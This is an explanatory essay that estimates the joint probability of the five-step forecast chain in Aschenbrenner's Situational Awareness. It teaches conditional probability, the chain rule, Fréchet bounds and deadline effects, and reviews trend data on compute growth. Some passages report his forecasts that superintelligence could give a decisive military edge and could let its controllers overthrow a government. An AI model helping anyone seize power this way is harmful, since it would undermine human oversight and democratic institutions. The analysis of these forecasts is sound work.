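# The joint probability of a chain of AI forecasts, from compute growth to geopolitical outcomes

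## The 2024 essay and the five claims it links

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often form a chain in which each development leads to the next, and the last is far removed from the original evidence. The probability of the whole chain depends on how likely each development is and how strongly the developments depend on one another. *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is a good example. It starts with the growth of computing power, ends with the US government directing the development of AI, and dates nearly every step in between.

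Axios reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that Aschenbrenner had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and had founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. The firm, a hedge fund that shares the essay's name, held $45 billion in assets at its peak and nearly collapsed in July 2026, according to Singh in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026).

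Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page series that he says draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. He argues that the computing power behind AI models will keep growing at its recent pace, and that by about 2027 this growth will yield systems able to do AI research. Huge numbers of these systems would then speed up that research until they produced something far beyond human ability. Whoever built it first could defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. He also argues that the US government will foresee this and take control of the work. These five claims (compute growth, AGI, an intelligence explosion, a decisive military advantage, government control) form a chain.

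### Compute growth and AGI

Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three. He counts effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, that adds one OOM, just as using ten times the computation would.

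The opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). It forecasts another 3 to 6 OOMs between then and the end of 2027, "with perhaps a best guess of ~5". The range combines growth in raw computation with improvements in algorithms. For raw computation, the chapter calls 2 OOMs "very likely", which would take a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and 3 OOMs "plausible", which would take one costing $100 billion or more. For algorithms, it forecasts 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. With 2 OOMs from algorithms, the total reaches 5 only with the larger cluster. Both of the long-run trends the chapter cites run at about half an OOM a year, so extending them for four years gives 4 OOMs, which is well within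 the forecast range but a tenth of the 100,000-fold increase in the best guess.

The step from there to AGI, artificial general intelligence, rests on an analogy with schooling and on a second kind of progress. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasons that another jump of the same size should lead to systems that match experts, though he calls the comparison "highly imperfect". The second kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", is fixing the obvious ways in which a capable model falls short in practice. One example is letting a model work through a problem on a scratchpad before it answers. Others still lay ahead in 2024: giving a model the background a new employee picks up in a month, letting it work on one task for weeks, and letting it operate a computer as a person does. Unhobbling doesn't fit neatly on the OOM scale, and he leaves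 it out of the count of 3 to 6.

Aschenbrenner concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for Lawfare, instead describes the essay's AGI as technology that can do complex knowledge work in general at or above human level. Aschenbrenner also expects AGI to automate nearly every job that people can do remotely, but only AI research matters for the chain, because automating it starts the next step.

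The same chapter contains the frankest doubts in the series. Developers had already trained their models on much of the usable internet, so without new methods, more computation would improve the models less and less. He sees "a very real chance things stall out" for this reason, though he guesses that the companies will find a way around the problem. "The error bars are large", he writes, and he lists ways his forecast could be wrong in both directions: unhobbling might stop at very good chatbots, decade-old trends might break, or a breakthrough might bring AGI sooner.

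An addendum to the chapter makes a weaker claim than the headline. Aschenbrenner argues that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute rather than calendar years, since nobody knows how much AGI needs. He estimates that effective compute will grow by about ten OOMs over the 2020s. This is unusually fast because it relies on gains that can happen only once, as companies raise their spending from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars and specialise their chips. After the early 2030s he expects a "slow slog". He therefore puts the modal (single most likely) year for AGI "later this decade or so", but adds that reasonable people can disagree about the median, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches one half.

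### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design its own successors. Aschenbrenner's version, in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness*, requires only that machines be good at AI research, which people do entirely on computers.

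His case rests on the number of automated researchers that a leading developer could run. He supposes that the developer will have tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 and estimates from 2024 prices that they could produce about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, the chips could do the thinking of roughly 200 million people. Setting half of the chips aside for experiments leaves 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

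Aschenbrenner assumes only a tenfold speedup from this roughly millionfold increase in effort. Algorithms had been improving by about half an OOM a year, so ten years of ordinary progress would amount to 5 OOMs. He thinks the automated researchers could deliver that much in a year or less. This would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from systems as capable as human experts. It would produce superintelligence, meaning AI systems vastly more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work.

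Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times more researchers would speed up progress only tenfold, which leaves him a wide margin for error. He needs it because researchers must test their ideas, and the additional researchers would still share the same chips. He takes this obstacle most seriously. His friend James Bradbury made the most compelling version of the objection: tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they add little to the progress of the leading companies, which suggests that chips are scarcer than ideas. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics work on other problems and lack access to the companies' methods, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments. He grants that uncertainty here is reasonable. He also accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job may prove hard to automate, which could cause a delay of a couple of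 years, and he thinks an overnight intelligence explosion is implausible. His "mainline expectation" is that it would take a year, at most a few years, and perhaps only a few months.

### Military advantage and government control

A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. The nuclear condition is hard to meet because a country that has lost every conventional battle can still retaliate with missiles from submarines. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter on rivalry with China, Aschenbrenner argues that "it seems likely" superintelligence would overcome even that threat. Better sensors might find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage the launchers, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

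He illustrates the scale of the effect with the Gulf War of 1991, in which he thinks the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because the systems would compress decades of weapons research into that time. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he finds it "plausible" that a lead of months would be enough. He cautions that nobody knows "the limits of science and the many frictions that could slow things down". He gives no year for the advantage itself, but he estimates that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

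The argument also requires one country to have a lead, because superintelligence gives no decisive advantage to a country whose rival gets it at the same time. Aschenbrenner does not take this lead for granted. He expects China to be able to build power stations faster than the United States and, unless American laboratories greatly improve their security, to steal the algorithms it lacks.

Security is also one of his main reasons for the remaining step, government control, in which the state takes over or directs the most advanced AI development. Aschenbrenner calls this The Project, after the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project", and elsewhere in the chapter he has it under way "by late 26/27/28". He imagines something closer to the Defense Department's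 relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to literal nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture in which the companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.

He shows almost no doubt that this will happen. He calls the project "inevitable" and says the open question is when. He insists that he is predicting it, not recommending it, but he spends most of the chapter arguing that a government project is the only sane option. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, observes that he both calls for a new Manhattan Project and expects one. A reader might therefore discount his certainty on this step a little more than on the others.

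Aschenbrenner also writes, in the chapter on the intelligence explosion, that whoever controls superintelligence will "quite possibly" have enough power to overthrow the US government, by hacking, persuasion, economic pressure or new weapons. In the chapter on The Project he applies this to company heads, who might be able to stage a coup if superintelligence is developed in private laboratories. He expects the government to take control of the laboratories partly because officials will want to rule this out. The chain includes government control but does not require anyone to attempt a coup.

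### How sure he is of the whole

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner never gives a probability that all five steps happen. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he says he has set out "the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade", but that he has "almost certainly" got important parts of it wrong and that there is a wide range of possibilities.

These statements are consistent, because the most likely scenario can still be improbable. If there are eleven possible futures, one with a probability of 20% and ten with 8% each, the first is by far the most likely, but there is an 80% chance that it won't happen. Similarly, the modal (most likely) year for AGI can have a low probability. A reader can therefore agree with Aschenbrenner about which scenario is most likely without accepting any particular probability for it.

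His wording also varies from step to step. He uses "very likely" and "strikingly plausible" for the claims closest to measured trends, "it seems likely" for the nuclear claim, and "inevitable" for the political forecast, which has no trend line behind it. Turning these words into probabilities takes judgement and requires knowing what each one applies to. "Strikingly plausible" describes AGI by 2027 as seen from 2024, which is an unconditional forecast. The "mainline expectation" of a year or so is conditional, because it describes how long the explosion would take once AGI exists.

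### Four terms from probability

If it rains on 30 of 100 working days, and a bus is late on 15 of the rainy days and 7 of the 70 dry ones, it is late on 22 days in all.

The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of what else happens. For the late bus it is 22%, and for rain it is 30%. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. The bus is late on 15 of the 30 rainy days, so the conditional probability of a late bus given rain is 50%. The probability of rain given a late bus is different, at 15 out of 22, or about 68%. The joint probability is the probability that both events happen, here 15 days in 100, or 15%. It can never be higher than the marginal probability of either event.

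Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. Rain and a late bus are not independent. If they were, the bus would be late on 22% of both rainy and dry days, and the probability of a rainy day with a late bus would be 22% of 30%, or 6.6%. That is less than half the true value.

The joint probability of the chain is the chance that all five steps happen. The conditional probability of a step is its chance given that the earlier steps have happened. Most of the chapter on the intelligence explosion concerns a conditional probability, since Aschenbrenner supposes AGI and asks what follows. A reader can therefore think AGI by 2027 is improbable and still accept nearly all of that chapter.

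### How the steps depend on one another

Aschenbrenner's dates do not have each step from compute growth to government control starting only after the one before, although listing them in that order suggests it. He gives three schedules in the series, and only the one in the chapter on The Project includes the government.

| Schedule | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | AGI in 2027, superintelligence in 2028 | – | – |
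| Slower | AI engineers with blind spots; work goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast | AI does over 90% of research; progress 3 times as fast or more | Progress 10 times as fast or more, then superintelligence | – |
| With the government | The mood in Washington turns sombre | Government project under way | Intelligence explosion under way | Superintelligence |

In November 2026 his forecasts were still close to the slower of the two technical schedules. According to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*, he forecast in a letter to his investors that 2027 would bring three years' worth of progress and that AI would be doing 95% of the research at Anthropic by that November. For 2028 he predicted "a civilization of alien geniuses", now on the condition that no regulatory ban gets in the way.

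On the schedule that includes the government, the project begins about a year before the intelligence explosion and two or three years before superintelligence. Officials act at that point because they expect a decisive military advantage that nobody has yet. Aschenbrenner writes that this expectation might form if scientists and executives come to agree that AGI is near, if an AI system gives a frightening demonstration, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical infrastructure, or if investigators discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the laboratories. His precedent is the atomic bomb. The United States launched its full-scale effort in December 1941, after a British report concluded that a bomb was inevitable and years before anyone had built one.

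The government step depends on what officials believe, so it could happen without the technical steps or lag behind them. Officials could take over the laboratories because they expect an intelligence explosion that never comes. They could also miss the signs and still be arguing when one starts. Aschenbrenner allows for this delay, although he is sure they would step in by the end.

Government control comes last in the list, but in Aschenbrenner's account it is also partly a cause of the military advantage. He doubts that a private company can protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and without that protection the United States would lose its lead and the decisive advantage that depends on it. A government project would provide the security. It would also pool the chips of several companies, which should speed up the intelligence explosion, though it might order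 a delay for safety, which would slow it down.

The technical steps depend on one another in a simpler way, though not strictly. An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research, more or less by definition, but AGI might not need all 5 OOMs of effective compute. Aschenbrenner suspects that models only somewhat better than GPT-4 could do the work of a remote employee once developers had removed their obvious handicaps. He also thinks superintelligence would arrive without an explosion, at the ordinary pace of progress, though later. A slower arrival would leave rivals more time to catch up.

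The useful conditional probability for each step is therefore conditioned on the events that step depends on. Putting government control last in the sequence means estimating the probability of a government project given that a decisive military advantage already exists. By Aschenbrenner's dates, though, the project would start at least two years before that advantage.

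## How to calculate the probability that every step happens

The chain rule, which multiplies conditional probabilities to get a joint probability, gives the same result for any order of the steps, so government control does not have to come last. The order does affect how easy the conditional probabilities are to estimate.

### The chain rule

In the late-bus example, the probability of rain times the probability of a late bus given rain is the joint probability: 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. For any two events A and B,

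P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

where P(B|A) is the probability of B given A. This is the definition of conditional probability, rearranged. P(B|A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the product.

More events need no new idea. Tsun, in *Independence*, a chapter of a course text on probability for computing, proves the general rule by treating everything that has already happened as a single event. "A and B" is an event like any other, so the probability of A, B and C together is P(A and B) × P(C|A,B), where the comma stands for "and". Replacing P(A and B) with its own product gives P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B). Let A be compute growth, B AGI, C the intelligence explosion, D the decisive military advantage and E government control. Two more rounds of the same substitution give the joint probability of the chain:

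P(A and B and C and D and E) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B) × P(D|A,B,C) × P(E|A,B,C,D)

Each factor is conditional on all the earlier steps, not only the previous one. In Tsun's example, the chance that the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades is 1 in 52. Given that, the chance that the next is the ten of clubs is 1 in 51, and given both, the chance that the third is the four of diamonds is 1 in 50. The chance of all three is 1 in 132,600.

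The draws in that example are not independent, because each card drawn changes the odds for the next, but the product is still exact. The rule holds however the events are connected, as long as they are possible, because a probability given an impossible event is undefined.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that all of them happen, even if the steps are correlated, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. People often object that only the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied, but that restriction applies only to marginal probabilities. A commenter raised this objection to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which multiplies a series of conditional probabilities. The forecasters replied that their factors were massively correlated. They had put the probability of the necessary growth in chip production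 at 46% given the earlier steps, and said that their unconditional figure would be "much, much lower".

### Any order gives the same product

The calculation can start with either the rain or the late bus. Of the 22 late days out of 100, 15 are rainy, and 0.22 × 15/22 is again 0.15. Tsun points out that this holds for any number of events. Five steps can be put in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and all 120 products are equal.

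A forecaster can therefore choose the order whose conditional probabilities are easiest to think about. Aschenbrenner's schedule for The Project has the government moving before the intelligence explosion, and this order fits it better:

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(E|A,B) × P(C|A,B,E) × P(D|A,B,C,E)

The forecaster estimates how likely a government project is once AGI exists, and then how likely an intelligence explosion is once that project exists.

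The steps can be taken in any order without changing the product, but the factors depend on the order. In an invented example for 2030, AGI has a probability of 0.5, and a government project has a probability of 0.6 if there is AGI and 0.1 if there is not. The probability of both is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. To start from the project instead, the forecaster needs its marginal probability, which is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The probability of AGI given a project is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86, and 0.35 × 0.86 is again 0.30. All the factors have to come from the same order. Multiplying the two conditional probabilities, 0.6 and 0.86, gives about 0.51, which isn't the probability of anything in the example.

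### Products of five

Suppose every step has the same probability given the steps before it. The table gives the running product.

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | After 2 steps | After 3 | After 4 | After all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

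A reader who finds each of the essay's five steps 80% likely, given the previous ones, should think the whole chain has about a one-in-three chance. Raising every step from 0.8 to 0.9 nearly doubles the result. Small disagreements about the steps can therefore add up to a large disagreement about the whole chain if they all run in the same direction. If a reader can say only that each conditional probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.59.

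Assuming that every step is equally likely simplifies the calculation, but very different estimates can give almost the same joint probability. Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2 give 0.16, while five steps at 0.7 give 0.17. A reader with one unlikely step can see where to look for evidence, because doubling that step to 0.4 doubles the joint probability, while becoming certain of one of the other steps raises it by only about 5%.

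You can also start with a target probability for the whole chain and work out how likely each step must be. If five steps are equally likely, each needs a probability equal to the fifth root of the target. A 50% chance for the whole chain requires about 87% at each step, a 90% chance requires about 98%, and a 10% chance requires about 63%.

The five steps can have unequal probabilities and still give a 0.5 chance overall. But if one step has a probability of 0.6 and the other four are equal, each of those four must be about 0.955. If any step has a conditional probability below 0.5, the whole chain is less likely than not, even if the other four are certain.

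### Limits from marginal probabilities alone

Sometimes a reader has only marginal probabilities, for example because each one comes from a different forecaster who considered a single question. These limit the joint probability but do not determine it. *Logic and Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) states that the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the probability of A and the probability of B.

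The probability that all five steps happen can be no higher than the smallest of their marginal probabilities, because the least likely step happens in every future where all five do. It can be no lower than 1 minus the sum of the steps' chances of failure, or 0 if that sum exceeds 1. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates both limits with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two claims, and the overlap between the matches stands for the probability that both claims are true. Laid end to end, the matches would measure 1.7, so inside the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. They can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

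Edgington calls one minus a probability its uncertainty. The rule is that the uncertainty of several claims together cannot exceed the sum of their separate uncertainties, which in the matchbox is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. It rests on a simple fact, which *On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) also uses in its derivation: the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Here the things are the failures of the steps. For five steps with marginal probabilities p1 to p5, the limits are

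max(0, p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 + p5 − 4) ≤ joint probability ≤ the smallest of p1 to p5

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds, after Fréchet's *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935), although George Boole had both limits in the nineteenth century. According to *George Boole and the Bell inequalities*, they are the best possible, so no argument from the same five numbers alone could narrow the range.

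If each of the five steps has a marginal probability of 0.9, each fails in 10 of 100 equally likely futures. If no two steps fail in the same future, 50 futures contain a failure and every step happens in the other 50. If all five steps fail in the same 10 futures, every step happens in the other 90. The joint probability is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. If each step has a marginal probability of 0.8, each fails in 20 futures, and the five sets of 20 can cover all 100, so the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.8.

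| Marginal probability of each of five steps | Lowest possible joint probability | If the steps are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

When every step is very probable, assuming independence gives a joint probability close to the lowest possible, because rare, independent failures seldom coincide. When the steps are less probable, the upper and lower limits are too far apart to be of much use. If each of the five steps has a marginal probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7.

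The lower limit, at which five probable steps have a joint probability of zero, describes some real situations. Edgington recalls a lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, but they can't all lose. If the results were independent, the probability that every ticket loses would be about 0.37. It is zero because one ticket's win guarantees that all the others lose, so the uncertainties add up in full. For the chain to come near its lower limit, the failure of one step would have to make the others more likely to succeed. One connection in Aschenbrenner's account works this way, since a government project that ordered a delay for safety would make a fast intelligence explosion less likely.

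Even when every pair of steps is independent, multiplying their probabilities can give the wrong joint probability. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) derives the lowest possible joint probability in this case. For five steps at 0.9 its formula gives 0.54, and for five at 0.8 it gives 0.16, compared with 0.33 in the table. A forecaster could therefore check all ten pairs of steps, find no connection in any of them, and still overestimate the joint probability by a factor of two. Full independence also requires the multiplication to hold for every larger group of steps.

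A logical connection between two steps can determine their joint probability exactly. An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research, so every future with an explosion also has AGI. If the marginal probability of AGI is 0.5 and that of an explosion is 0.3, the probability of both is 0.3, the highest value those marginals allow. Multiplying the two gives 0.15, which is too low because the 0.3 already accounts for the chance that AGI never comes. The correct conditional probability for the chain rule is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

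Engineers and risk analysts face the same problem when they know how often single components fail but not whether they fail together. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) was partly inspired by work on software reliability. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, proposes keeping whatever is known about each input and computing the outcome for every form of dependence compatible with that information. In Iskandar's illustrative decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes, but only because they relied on an assumption that the analyst had no evidence for.

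### Splitting a step in two

Each additional probability below one makes the product smaller, so a forecast with many steps can look improbable just because it is long. But the number of steps depends on how finely the forecaster divides the same events.

Suppose that AGI has a probability of 0.6 given compute growth. Aschenbrenner's main worry about this step is that developers are running out of text to train on, so a reader might split it into two: developers find a way around the shortage, and the resulting models can do the full job of an AI researcher. If the first has a probability of 0.8, and the second has a probability of 0.75 given the first, their product is 0.6. The chain now has six factors and the same joint probability. This split reverses the step in Tsun's proof that treats several events as one.

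The joint probability also stays the same if the reader splits every step. Five steps at 0.8 give 0.33. Splitting each into two equally likely parts gives ten steps at about 0.894, and splitting each into four gives twenty at about 0.946. Both chains still give 0.33. A reader who splits each step in two but assigns 0.8 to all ten parts gets 0.11. This changes the forecast, because two parts at 0.8 give the original step a probability of only 0.64.

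When a forecaster splits a step in two, the product of the halves has to equal the probability of the original step. If AGI had a 0.2 probability of arriving even while the shortage of text persisted, the probability of AGI given compute growth would be 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. The product of the halves, 0.6, would leave out the 0.04 probability that AGI arrives despite the shortage. A forecaster who splits a step by naming one route has to add the probabilities of the others.

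Adding a new claim to the chain, unlike splitting an old one, can lower the joint probability. If the chain also required China to build a rival project, for example, its probability would fall or stay the same. A longer chain can't be more likely than a shorter one if it includes all of the shorter one's claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a valid argument with three premises that each have an uncertainty of 1/11. The conclusion then has an uncertainty of at most 3/11, and a fourth such premise raises that limit to 4/11.

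Splitting an event into stages can make its probability easier to estimate. *Multiplication Rule and Law of Total Probability*, a textbook chapter, recommends this when the conditional probability of each stage is easy to find, and uses shared birthdays as an example. Few people could say directly how likely it is that 30 people all have different birthdays. But the second person must avoid only one date out of 365, the third must avoid two, and the thirtieth must avoid 29. Each of these 29 stages has a probability of at least 0.92, and their product is 0.29. The probabilities in a chain of AI forecasts can't be found by counting, so splitting the chain helps only if there is better evidence about the individual steps than about the whole.

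### Deadlines

A probability for a claim such as "superintelligence will exist" means little without a date. Dates make the probabilities harder to multiply, because a step that happens late leaves less time for the next one.

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030. She gives AGI a probability of 0.15 of arriving in 2027, 0.15 in 2028, 0.10 in 2029 and 0.10 in 2030, for a total of 0.50. If AGI arrives in 2027, she gives superintelligence a 0.6 chance of following by the end of 2030. That chance drops to 0.5 if AGI arrives in 2028, 0.3 for 2029 and 0.05 for 2030. She assumes that superintelligence cannot come before AGI.

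| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030, given that year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| 2028 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 2029 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 2030 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Later or never | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.20 |

Each row is a two-step chain, and the rows' probabilities can be added because AGI can first arrive in only one year. This is the law of total probability, which the University of Washington's *CSE 312* (2026) course notes give as a sum over a partition, a set of cases that do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

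By the chain rule, the probability of both AGI and superintelligence by the end of 2030 is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The 0.5 is the probability of AGI by 2030, and the 0.4 is the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030, given AGI at some point before then. The 0.4 is an average over the four possible years of AGI's arrival, weighted by how likely each one is, and equals 0.20 / 0.50. Multiplying by 0.6 instead gives 0.30, which is 50% too high, because the 0.6 applies only if AGI arrives in 2027 and leaves more than three years for superintelligence to follow.

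A delay also reduces the probability of later steps by a larger proportion than that of earlier ones. If the AGI forecast shifts a year later, so that the same four probabilities apply to 2028 through 2031, the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 falls by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40, and the probability of superintelligence by then falls by more than a third, from 0.20 to 0.125.

The result also depends on which dates the chain includes. If it requires AGI in 2027, the date Aschenbrenner gives, and superintelligence by the end of 2030, only the top row of the table counts and the probability is 0.09. If it requires only that both happen by the end of 2030, the probability is 0.20. Two readers could therefore agree on every number in the table and still differ by a factor of two on the probability of the scenario.

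To add a third step, the forecaster needs to know when superintelligence arrives, not only whether it arrives in time. Suppose that, after AGI in 2027, the 0.6 chance of superintelligence is split equally between 2028, 2029 and 2030, and that the chance of a decisive military advantage following by the end of 2030 is 0.5, 0.2 and 0 respectively. Given AGI in 2027, the chance of both superintelligence and a decisive military advantage is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14, less than a quarter of the 0.6 for superintelligence alone. The shortage of time affects government control less, because it can happen before the technical steps finish.

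## The technical steps from compute growth to an intelligence explosion

All three of Aschenbrenner's technical steps have some data behind them, but each has less than the one before. Researchers can measure compute growth fairly directly. For AGI, they have test results and forecasts. For an intelligence explosion, they have a few economic models that use whatever numbers the laboratories have published. The range of defensible probabilities therefore widens with each step.

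### Compute growth

Compute growth is the first step in the chain, so its conditional probability equals its marginal probability. Aschenbrenner bases his case on two trends, growth in raw training compute and improvements in algorithms, each of which had been adding about half an order of magnitude a year.

Raw computation has grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows by a factor of 5 a year, or 0.7 OOM, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the period since 2020. Four years at that rate would add 2.8 OOMs, close to the 3 that Aschenbrenner called only "plausible" in 2024.

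The latest part of this trend is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that data on the training compute of newer models has been scarce since 2024. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic operations on a chip), roughly 25 times as many as GPT-4 took.

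The supply of chips may also limit the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 OOM. Training compute can grow faster than that only while each record run uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. If its growth slowed to 0.4 OOM in 2027, the four-year total would fall from 2.8 OOMs to 2.5. The same slowdown from 2028 to 2031 would reduce growth over those years by 1.2 OOMs. A slowdown would therefore have little effect on a forecast for 2027 but a large effect on a forecast of AGI in the early 2030s.

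Estimates of algorithmic progress range from well below Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year to more than three times his figure. The last row of this table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the rest.

| What the estimate covers | Gain a year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
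| Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training), small models | 1.5× | 0.2 |
| Pretraining, frontier-sized models | 2.5× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, compute needed for a fixed performance | 3× | 0.5 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5× | 0.5 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10× | 1.0 |
| Matching an ability that another model already has | 16× to 60× | 1.2 to 1.8 |

Aschenbrenner's figure is in the middle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, notes that three separate sources, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, put the gain at about 3 to 4 times a year. MIRI's figure is much higher because it tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. Followers can copy what the leader has worked out, whereas the essay's forecast is about the leader.

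Adding the trends in raw computation and algorithmic progress gives rough probabilities for Aschenbrenner's forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of algorithmic progress into a distribution centred on 0.4 OOM a year, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 0.9. Combined with Epoch AI's interval for raw computation, that gives a central total of 4.4 OOMs over the four years to the end of 2027. On these figures, growth of at least 3 OOMs, the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range, is almost certain. The probability of at least 4 OOMs is about three in four, and the probability of at least 5, his best guess, is about one in five. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows 3.5-fold a year, the central total is 5.0 OOMs, and growth of at least 5 has an even chance.

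Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, reach a similar total by a different method. They multiply annual growth in chip performance per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (3 times), and round the product down to 10 times a year, or 1 OOM. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they and Tadepalli use some of the same measurements of algorithmic progress.

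*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's scorecard with evidence up to 21 May 2026, finds that most of the essay's technical forecasts that it examines had come true or were on course. Aschenbrenner expected models to improve by thinking for far longer before answering, and OpenAI's o1 did this within months. He expected the next generation or two of models to master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science on which the best score was then about 60%, and by May 2026 a Google model had scored 94.3%. He also expected electrical power to limit the American build-out more than chips. The blogger grants that a careful reader of the industry press could have predicted most of this. These results are good evidence for compute growth and "unhobbling", but they don't test whether AGI or an intelligence explosion follows.

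The probability a reader assigns to compute growth depends on how much growth is required, from about 0.95 for 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 for 5. Requiring only 3 OOMs lowers the probability of AGI given compute growth, because that probability then covers futures in which developers had as little as a hundredth of the compute that Aschenbrenner expected.

### From compute to AGI

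The essay's argument for AGI depends on the claims that more effective compute will keep improving models as it has in the past, and that a particular amount of improvement is enough to do an AI researcher's job. Genewein and colleagues consider growth in compute easier to forecast and find it hard to say how compute translates into ability. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying compute by ten, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in ability, but if ability grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too.

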